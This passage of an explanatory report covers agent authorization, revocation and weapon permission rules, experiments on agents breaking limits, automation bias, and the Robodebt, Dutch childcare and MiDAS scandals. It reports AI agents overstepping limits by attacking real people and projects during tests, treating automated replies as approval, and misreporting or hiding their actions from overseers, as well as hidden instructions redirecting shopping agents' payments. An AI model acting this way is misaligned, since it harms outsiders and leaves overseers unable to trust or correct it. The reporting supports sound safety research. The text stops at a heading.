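AP2 leaves the choice of issuer open, since the credential provider could be a wallet, the merchant or even the company behind the shopping agent. Its example flows include no message for cancelling an open mandate and rely on expiry instead. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample payment mandate lasts one hour. If the buyer objected before a token was created, the credential provider could presumably refuse to create it, but the buyer would need to know whom to contact.

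A buyer who no longer trusts the agent's company would therefore do best to ask the bank to refuse payment, which it can do under the card-based versions of all these schemes.

### Why revocation can come too late

A company's purchasing agent makes four purchases a minute at $50 each. Its credential lasts 15 minutes, and sellers check the signature and expiry time but not whether the company has revoked the credential. If the company revokes the credential just after issuing it, the agent can keep buying for 15 minutes and spend another $3,000.

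Sub-agents can make this worse. Just before its credential expires, the agent issues a new 15-minute credential to a sub-agent, which later does the same for a second sub-agent. If all three buy in turn at the same rate, spending continues for 45 minutes.

| Arrangement | Purchases continue for | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| One 15-minute credential | 15 minutes | $3,000 |
| Agent, then two levels of sub-agent | 45 minutes | $9,000 |
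| Either of these with a shared $500 cap | 2.5 minutes | $500 |

Requiring each credential to expire no later than the one it came from would bring the $9,000 back to $3,000. The shared cap does better because it limits the loss even if nobody notices the problem for days. All the agents have to draw on the same cap, since three agents with separate $500 caps could spend $1,500.

The cap has two drawbacks. At $200 a minute, the agent reaches it after two and a half minutes of ordinary work, so somebody has to keep approving more money. If a program approves it automatically, the cap stops protecting the company until someone turns the program off. A service also has to count every purchase before it goes through, and that service could check for revocation at the same time. Short-lived credentials without further checks therefore make most sense where a live check is impossible or too slow.

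Live checks also miss some actions. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a controller cancels a task, receives confirmation, revokes the token and sees the program exit. But a queue has already accepted one of the agent's messages, and a worker program on another computer later uses it to complete a reservation. Two common standards for connecting agents, MCP and A2A, treat cancellation as a request that the other side will try to honour.

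Zhu and Wang's protocol withdraws a permission without deleting everything the agent ever touched, because the same worker may also serve another department with its own valid permission. A central ledger first retires the permission, so nobody can issue new credentials under it. Each service that can carry out an action then blocks requests that depend on the retired permission and reports what it accepted earlier. Finally, a coordinator compares the reports and checks for messages still in transit between services. The shared worker may continue, but only under the other department's permission.

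The coordinator can conclude that the permission no longer works anywhere, that it still works somewhere, or that the evidence is inconclusive. If a service does not respond, the coordinator treats its status as unknown rather than assuming the withdrawal succeeded. This is sensible, but a company that depends on an outside service whose state it cannot confirm may never get a clear answer.

In the tests, a late action went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the permission without using fences. It failed in both runs that retired the permission and used fences.

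*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) numbers each version of an agent's permission so that a gateway can reject actions queued under an old version. For example, a trading agent queues an order under version 41. The market then moves outside the conditions in which the owner tested the agent, so the system cuts the agent's trading limit and issues version 42. When the order reaches the gateway, the gateway rejects it because it carries the old number. The agent can recover its former limit if new evidence supports it, but can never exceed the ceiling its owner declared.

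The evidence behind these designs varies a great deal:

| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| OAuth and card-network tokens | Everyday use, though not designed for long chains of agents |
| AP2 | Published specification and sample code |
| Live delegation graph (Ibrahim and Li) | Proofs; speed tests on large synthetic models |
| Divided budgets (Zhu and Wang) | Proofs; 32 test decisions, repeated with two public agent systems |
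| Fences and reports (Zhu and Wang) | Proofs; 17 test cases without real service providers |
| Agent identity scheme (Ramil and colleagues) | Three theorems |
| Numbered permissions (Shajari) | Tests with a simulated trading broker |

All the proofs depend on assumptions. Zhu and Wang's two proofs assume that every route to a protected action passes through a checkpoint. A shop password left in an old settings file would open a route around the checkpoint, and companies often don't know where all their passwords are.

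Common standards might eventually make such checkpoints easier to build. *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026) proposes rules for granting limited permissions, delegating them between agents and communicating revocations. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) would add delegation chains to existing OAuth tokens. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that lapse after six months unless renewed.

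### Permission checks on a weapon

A loitering munition raises the same problems, with less time and often no network. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli proposes placing the permission check outside the AI model, at the point where the system acts. He cites attackers who in 2025 got a model to carry out most of a cyberattack by presenting it as an authorised defensive exercise. An opponent who can manipulate the model can probably also bypass safeguards inside it. A separate mechanism, ideally with hardware that the model does not control, would not be part of the exchange between the opponent and the model.

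Under his rule, a system may not take a high-stakes action without approval, so a broken radio link cannot count as consent. The weapon could still gather sensor data or reposition by itself, because mistakes in those steps do little harm, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's approval.

In a second article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli discusses permission to strike that a commander grants before launch and the weapon can lose when its navigation or sensors degrade. Directive 3000.09 already requires a weapon to stop or seek operator input if it cannot complete an attack within its limits. He asks what should happen when the readings improve. If one good reading restores full permission, a weapon near the threshold could repeatedly gain and lose permission to strike.

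One proposal is to withdraw a weapon's permission at once and restore it slowly. Thermostats work in a similar way, switching the heating on and off at slightly different temperatures so that it does not keep turning on and off. To regain permission, the weapon would need good evidence for some time, confirmation from an independent source, fresh approval from an operator, or a combination of these. Permission would also be tied to the evidence behind it, so a change of target track or software version would require a new check.

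The rule for restoring permission can greatly change how long a weapon waits to regain it. Suppose a jammed sensor gives one reading a second, and each reading independently has a one-in-five chance of being clean. If one clean reading restores permission, the average wait is 5 seconds. If the rule requires ten in a row, the average wait is 5 + 5² + … + 5¹⁰ = 12,207,030 seconds, or about 141 days, because each bad reading resets the count to zero. A munition with two hours of flying time would have less than one chance in a thousand of regaining permission while the jamming lasted. If the jamming ended, it would regain permission after ten seconds of clean readings.

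The 141-day figure assumes that the readings are independent, and an enemy can break that assumption by timing the jamming. If a jammer runs for 40 seconds and stops for 10, one reading in five is still clean, but the clean readings come in a row and permission returns every 50 seconds. The enemy can choose that moment, perhaps when a decoy is in view, and might also feed the sensor false signals that look clean. Smoke and hills also cause long runs of good and bad readings, so the figure would be misleading even without an enemy. These problems are a good reason to require a second kind of sensor or an operator's approval as well as a longer wait.

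Oktenli wants testers to test the recovery rule directly by pulsing interference and plotting what the weapon is permitted to do from second to second. The Pentagon's test manual already calls for trials under electronic attack and in degraded states, but he points out that it does not yet make the weapon's changing permission a standard measurement.

The obvious objection is that if jamming takes away a weapon's permission to strike, an enemy can protect an area by jamming it constantly. The ten-in-a-row rule makes this easier, because the jammer has to spoil only one reading in every ten.

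Oktenli replies that leaving the permission in place would not defeat the jamming, and the weapon would attack on doubtful evidence. He proposes that the weapon lose only the permissions that depend on the failed evidence. It could still navigate, follow a target, relay data or fly to a safe area, and it might still attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

This reply justifies the restriction, but tanks that a munition can follow and not attack are still safe until the jamming stops or other sensors confirm the target. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many mistaken strikes the rule prevents, and neither article has test data on that.

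### Did the grantor have the right to grant?

All of these designs assume that whoever grants a permission has the right to grant it. Zhu and Wang's proofs begin with a "root" that holds the original authority, and Shajari's system accepts whatever ceiling the owner declares. A signature under AP2 can show that the holder of a particular key approved the purchase of a $110 pair of shoes, but not whether an employee may buy them with a company travel card.

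An employer can limit what staff can authorize an agent to buy by giving them credentials that work only for flights and hotels. An employee then cannot pass on permission to buy shoes. But the software does not check the employer's own authority to set that rule, which comes from contracts and company law.

The software also does not check whether a statute authorizes an action. The benefits agency could give its debt program a correctly signed credential that allows 500 letters a day and expires every evening, and could record each letter in a log that nobody can alter. Every letter would pass the software's check even though the agency lacks the statutory power to send it.

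## Experiments on whether agents keep to their limits and supervisors notice

A limit that no software enforces depends on the agent following its instructions and on a person noticing when it does not. Researchers have tested both.

### AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures what new AI models can do, including whether criminals could misuse them. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models. In each run, an agent had to find a hidden piece of data on simulated networks. The agents could use the real internet to download tools, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers, the filters that AI companies use to block hacking.

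In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
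| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used what it had left. The other five models might still break the limits occasionally, even though all 44 of their runs were clean. If they broke the limits in one run out of 20, 44 runs would all be clean about one time in ten.

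AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was unclear whether models with safety training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI took three days to notice the unsanctioned actions, which began on 25 July. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents' actions as they happened, and it learned of them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

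AISI researchers later recreated the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers also rewrote the agent's summary of events to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5.

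Anthropic ran a separate test that restarted the agent from one point in the original record, when it was already well into the task. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. For complete runs, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figure of nine in 43, or 21%.

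Smaller breaches are common. According to The Decoder, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported a week before the incident that all five models in its hacking tests sometimes attempted something out of scope or prohibited. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). An automated monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less.

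When researchers questioned the models afterwards, the models did not reliably disclose what they had tried, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention these attempts either. An auditor who relies on an agent's own account would therefore miss many breaches.

### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI published a pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. This time the internet was simulated too. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers again off, Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave GPT-5.5 a smaller set of tests.

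AISI then changed the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, it sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead on the grounds that it was harmless or not expressly forbidden.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that requires approval but lets software answer the requests could get the same result.

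Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. One test recreated the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Without its usual safeguards, Astra never exceeded its permission, while Sol did in 48% of cases, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra (about one per 1,600 tasks) and 73 for Sol (about one per 740), according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

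Both sets of results can be right because they come from different kinds of task. The flagged cases in the large simulation resembled office and software work, where an agent seldom has much reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI set a hacking task and gave the agent outside targets. A further weakness of the Hugging Face test is that a company can train a model to avoid a failure it already knows about. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify how one of its tests related to the model's training and to that incident. In the update, OpenAI also warned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

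AISI's 29.2% figure does not measure how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, and AISI said the main limitation of its test was that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model described its actions inaccurately. It also used outside tools and services without asking, sometimes when doing so could be unsafe.

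The press accounts give no failure rates or numbers of runs, so it is hard to compare this model with the ones AISI tested, but they do suggest a reason for the problem. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. For example, if the first shop has no shoes in the right size, a persistent agent tries another. Most buyers want this, but it exceeds the agent's permission if the buyer approved only the first shop.

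Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause and keep the same base model for later versions. It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to system card passages quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Problems with honest reporting were one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, so that problem remained. OpenAI itself ran the tests, set the standard and decided when a model had met it.

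### Agents that shop

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, describes a simulated market in which agents acting for up to 100 customers dealt with agents acting for up to 300 businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering a better product.

The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the buyers. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, hidden instructions redirected all payments to the dishonest business. These models are now old, no real money changed hands, and no person was available to confirm purchases, so the rates are weak evidence about today's products.

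The two failures need different remedies. A signed list of approved shops would have stopped payments to an unlisted business, but no list or spending limit would make an agent compare offers before it buys. Buyer agents can also agree to pay more than their budget, as some did when Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had them haggle with seller agents over consumer goods in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025).

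### Do people follow a machine's bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided which of several teachers should lose their contract. They saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it.

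The first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, and the third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no greater tendency to follow the algorithm than the expert. This doesn't rule out excessive trust in algorithms, because people who trusted both sources far too much would produce the same result. It does count against the idea that officials defer to a computer merely because it is a computer.

In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had just become public, had made officials more alert to discrimination.

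Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. (Michael Horowitz also led the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's weapons directive.) Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy, then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and a soldier with months of training on one system may behave differently.

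Professionals overseeing a biased system can also fail to prevent discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

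A more accurate system can make its supervisor less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI help of varying quality for assessing job applications. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one.

### How often users let agents act alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

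These data are observational, so they cannot show that experience caused the change. People who dislike the product stop using it, and those who stay may have been more trusting from the start. The figures are still consistent with a shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, but they do not measure how many mistakes either group caught.

Anthropic also reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. Users may be approving requests carelessly, or most of the requests may be harmless. To find out, someone would have to identify the requests that deserved a refusal and count how many of them users approved.

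### Green's objection to human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them rely on people to spot and correct a particular algorithm's errors, which people mostly cannot do.

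His second, more original argument is that a promise of human oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. An agency that could not defend stopping disability payments on a score alone can do so if a caseworker signs off, even if the signature changes almost nothing. When a claimant is wrongly cut off, the caseworker takes the blame, though the agency chose the system.

One reply is that agencies can train their reviewers. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found, in a simulated flying task, that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions from the computer. It did not help them notice problems that the computer failed to report, and working in pairs helped with neither. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, could consult a language model while diagnosing cases. Those whose advice contained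 deliberate errors in half the cases still scored lower, at 73.3% against 84.9% for those with error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the effect of the errors.

Reducing workload might help more. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. An agency that requires a page of written reasons to reject a suspension, but none to approve one, might therefore see fewer rejections.

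In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo and colleagues, 2024), participants judged criminal defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it before forming their own view. In a study of 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs that made people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Participants rated the most effective designs least favourably, which would give an agency or a shopping company a reason to drop them.

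These studies weaken Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, since reviewers do better under some conditions than others. His argument about legitimacy still holds, because an agency can promise oversight without providing any of the conditions that help reviewers. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before a public body approves the plan. An agency could collect this evidence without much difficulty. It could slip 50 suspensions that it knows to be wrong into the caseworkers' ordinary queue, hold back the suspension letters and count how many of the wrong suspensions the caseworkers reject.

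### Which results carry over to other sectors

AISI's findings about broken limits apply most directly to commercial agents, because companies build them on similar models. The findings do not apply to a debt program that follows fixed rules, which can apply a bad rule to everyone but cannot search for a way around an instruction. A simple loitering munition is closer to the debt program in this respect, but military planning software built on a language model could well have the same faults as commercial agents.

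The finding that agents misreport their work applies wherever a language model writes the record. An officer reading an AI summary of why the system proposed a target needs a record that the model did not write, and so does a shopper reading an agent's explanation of why it chose a shop.

Results on reviewers carry over less well, mainly because the time available is very different. A benefits agency can have caseworkers reach their own view before they see the score, which adds a few minutes per file. A ship's crew with seconds to respond to a missile cannot do that, and no experiment on teachers' contracts or job applications shows what the crew would do. Dell'Acqua's result is still worrying for weapons, because operators of a system that is nearly always right get little practice at noticing when it is wrong, and one missed error can kill people.

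Shoppers also have more reason than caseworkers to check what they approve, at least for large sums, because they lose their own money on a bad purchase. When a caseworker approves a wrong suspension, the claimant loses the payment and the caseworker loses nothing immediately. A high approval rate is therefore more suspect in a benefits office than among people spending their own money.

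## Inquiries into government systems that acted without legal authority

Unlike an experiment, a public inquiry can sometimes show whether officials kept running a system they knew was unlawful, because it can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview of its findings.

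The government used Robodebt to pursue people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings while on benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the income each person had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain the difference online, the program divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. It recorded a debt whenever that average was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight.

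### How averaging creates a debt

Australian law bases the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December and claims nothing. Her job then ends, and from January to June she earns nothing and receives A$600 a fortnight in benefits. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (All these figures are invented.)

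| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | A$200 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

The apparent overpayment comes to A$5,200 over 13 fortnights. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, which would raise the demand to A$5,720, although she owes nothing.

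If her employer had told the tax office that the job ended in December, the program would have spread the A$26,000 over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Even accurate dates would not have helped a casual worker who had six shifts one fortnight and none the next.

The department had used tax data for years, but only to pick about 20,000 files a year for an officer to check, if necessary by asking the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 suspected overpayments from three financial years with as few staff as possible. Its designers left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The debts went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. By late January 2017, the online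 system had used income averaging to calculate debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through it.

### How Cabinet came to approve it

According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, Human Services set out the scheme's main features in a June 2014 minute that did not identify legislation as an obstacle. Late that year, in-house lawyers at Social Services, the department responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department's policy staff said more firmly that it was not.

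In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, received a minute stating that the scheme would need a change in the law. He signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the legislation. But by 3 March the draft for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the way the department assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

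The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Very senior people therefore approved the scheme on the basis of a document that left out its central feature. Even a fully informed Cabinet could not have made averaging lawful, because that required an act of parliament. The royal commission pointed out that such an act would have retrospectively changed the rules under which people had already received their benefits, and would certainly have met opposition.

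### Why it took until 2019 to stop

Human Services ran pilots in 2015 and was sending 20,000 notices a week from September 2016. By that December, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had also written to the minister explaining why averaging was inaccurate. In January 2017 the department paused the online system while it made improvements.

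An investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints against federal agencies, could have stopped the scheme but instead led to the end of the pause. When he asked whether averaging was lawful, Social Services gave him a new in-house opinion that cited no statute or case and said averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". When he asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and told him the scheme had since changed to give people a chance to correct the figures. That was untrue, since the plan had always included that chance. He reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

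Ministers then cited his report in reply to critics. Officials had misled him, and his report was worse than no outside check because it gave the department an answer to anyone who asked about legality.

Individual appeals also failed to stop the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could cancel debts, ruled several times that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases without appealing and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not easily learn of them. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and nobody had it finalised.

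Two claimants then went to the Federal Court. In the first case, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But its lawyers suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, with a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would no longer base debts on averaging alone.

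That was about five years after the first legal warning. Ministers and the heads of the two departments could have stopped the scheme at any point in those years. The Ombudsman could only investigate and recommend, and the tribunal could only cancel debts one at a time.

### Refunds and sanctions

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It also settled a class action in November 2020. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, it paid about A$112 million under that settlement in 2022, with each payment calculated much like interest on the money the person had repaid.

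The royal commission's evidence then reopened the case. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, SBS reported. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) required people to register by 6 March 2026 in order to claim. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the claimants' lawyers expected to start paying before the end of 2026, seven years after the scheme ended.

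Nobody faces prosecution as a result of the corruption inquiry. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but that the other four people the royal commission had referred, including Morrison, had not. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions they made to it are inadmissible in a criminal trial. The corruption commission had decided in 2024 not to investigate any of the six, but reversed that decision after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of them.

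The royal commission recommended that a proposal going to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. Under that rule, ministers would have received the 2014 opinion along with the savings estimate. The corruption commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies deal with the Ombudsman. The royal commission also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions for technical faults and for their effect on people.

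### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance that covers part of their childcare costs. From 2012 the office treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). A risk-scoring model helped choose which applications staff would examine. The office used dual nationality as one criterion for selecting suspects, according to NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021).

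The debts came from an all-or-nothing reading of the statute, not from a software calculation as in Robodebt. Suppose a year's childcare cost €11,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and the parents paid only €500 of their €1,000 share. The tax office could demand the whole €10,000 back, not just €500.

Dutch parents also had less hope of winning an appeal than Robodebt's claimants, because the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the law allowed the tax office to reclaim a proportionate amount. Until then, officials could say with some justification that the courts supported them. That support did not justify using nationality to pick suspects or cutting off families without giving reasons.

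Parents and their lawyers objected first. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer at the tax office, advised that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. In August the national ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of the same group. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL kept reporting on the case, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for documents.

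The Dutch House of Representatives began its own inquiry in July 2020, took evidence under oath and published its report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), that December. According to AP, the report concluded that officials had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law and that even an administrative error could set off a fraud investigation. Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) says the report blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges. Spreading the blame seems right, since parliament had passed the statute and judges had upheld the harshest reading of it.

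The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, though most ministers stayed on as caretakers. Dutch News (2021) reported that at least 10,000 people had been labelled as fraudsters and that each had been promised at least €30,000, which implies a total of at least €300 million. The count later rose well above 10,000 as more parents applied.

In February 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry published its report on how the scandal could have happened, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"). Money could not repair some of the harm. The inquiry's first witnesses, Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, were still fighting to get their children back from foster care, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

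### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013, the US state of Michigan launched the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant questions, often through an online account the person no longer checked, and it could treat a failure to reply as fraud. In some cases it also spread a quarter's earnings evenly across the weeks, the same mistake Robodebt made with fortnights.

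Michigan's fraud penalties were meant for people who had lied on purpose, but a program that finds fraud because someone did not answer does so without evidence of a lie. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 might have to repay that amount plus another $4,000.

The state's own review found that 93% of the fraud findings it checked were wrong, a total of more than 20,000 false accusations between 2013 and 2015, according to Boing Boing (2016), quoting the *Guardian*. Another 30,000 accusations had yet to be reviewed, and their error rate could have been different. The penalties went into a fund that legislators later drew on to balance the state budget.

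Claimants and their lawyers were the first to object, and some of them sued in federal court in 2015. A local television station, FOX 17, also ran a series of reports on innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars. The agency could stop the automated findings itself, and a spokesman told Michigan Public (2016) that it had done so in August 2015, after which trained staff investigated and decided every fraud case. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) dates the promise of staff checks to that autumn. The state's Auditor General published that audit in April 2016, too late to have ended the practice, though the audit may well have led the agency to act sooner while it was in progress. The audit found that the agency needed to explain more clearly to people why it was accusing them.

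In December 2016 Michigan's legislature wrote the change into law, so the agency presumably cannot resume automated fraud findings on its own. In 2022 the state's supreme court held that claimants could sue the state for damages for denying them due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle their class action.

Michigan withdrew only one of MiDAS's permissions and kept using it for other work. A later state audit found that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had undercalculated fraud penalties at least 49.4% of the time and had not programmed the software correctly, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. In December 2023 the agency was still promising to replace MiDAS, according to its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023).

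Much less is known about who approved Michigan's fraud rule and whether any lawyer had cleared it, because the state held no inquiry like the royal commission.

### SyRI, which had a statute

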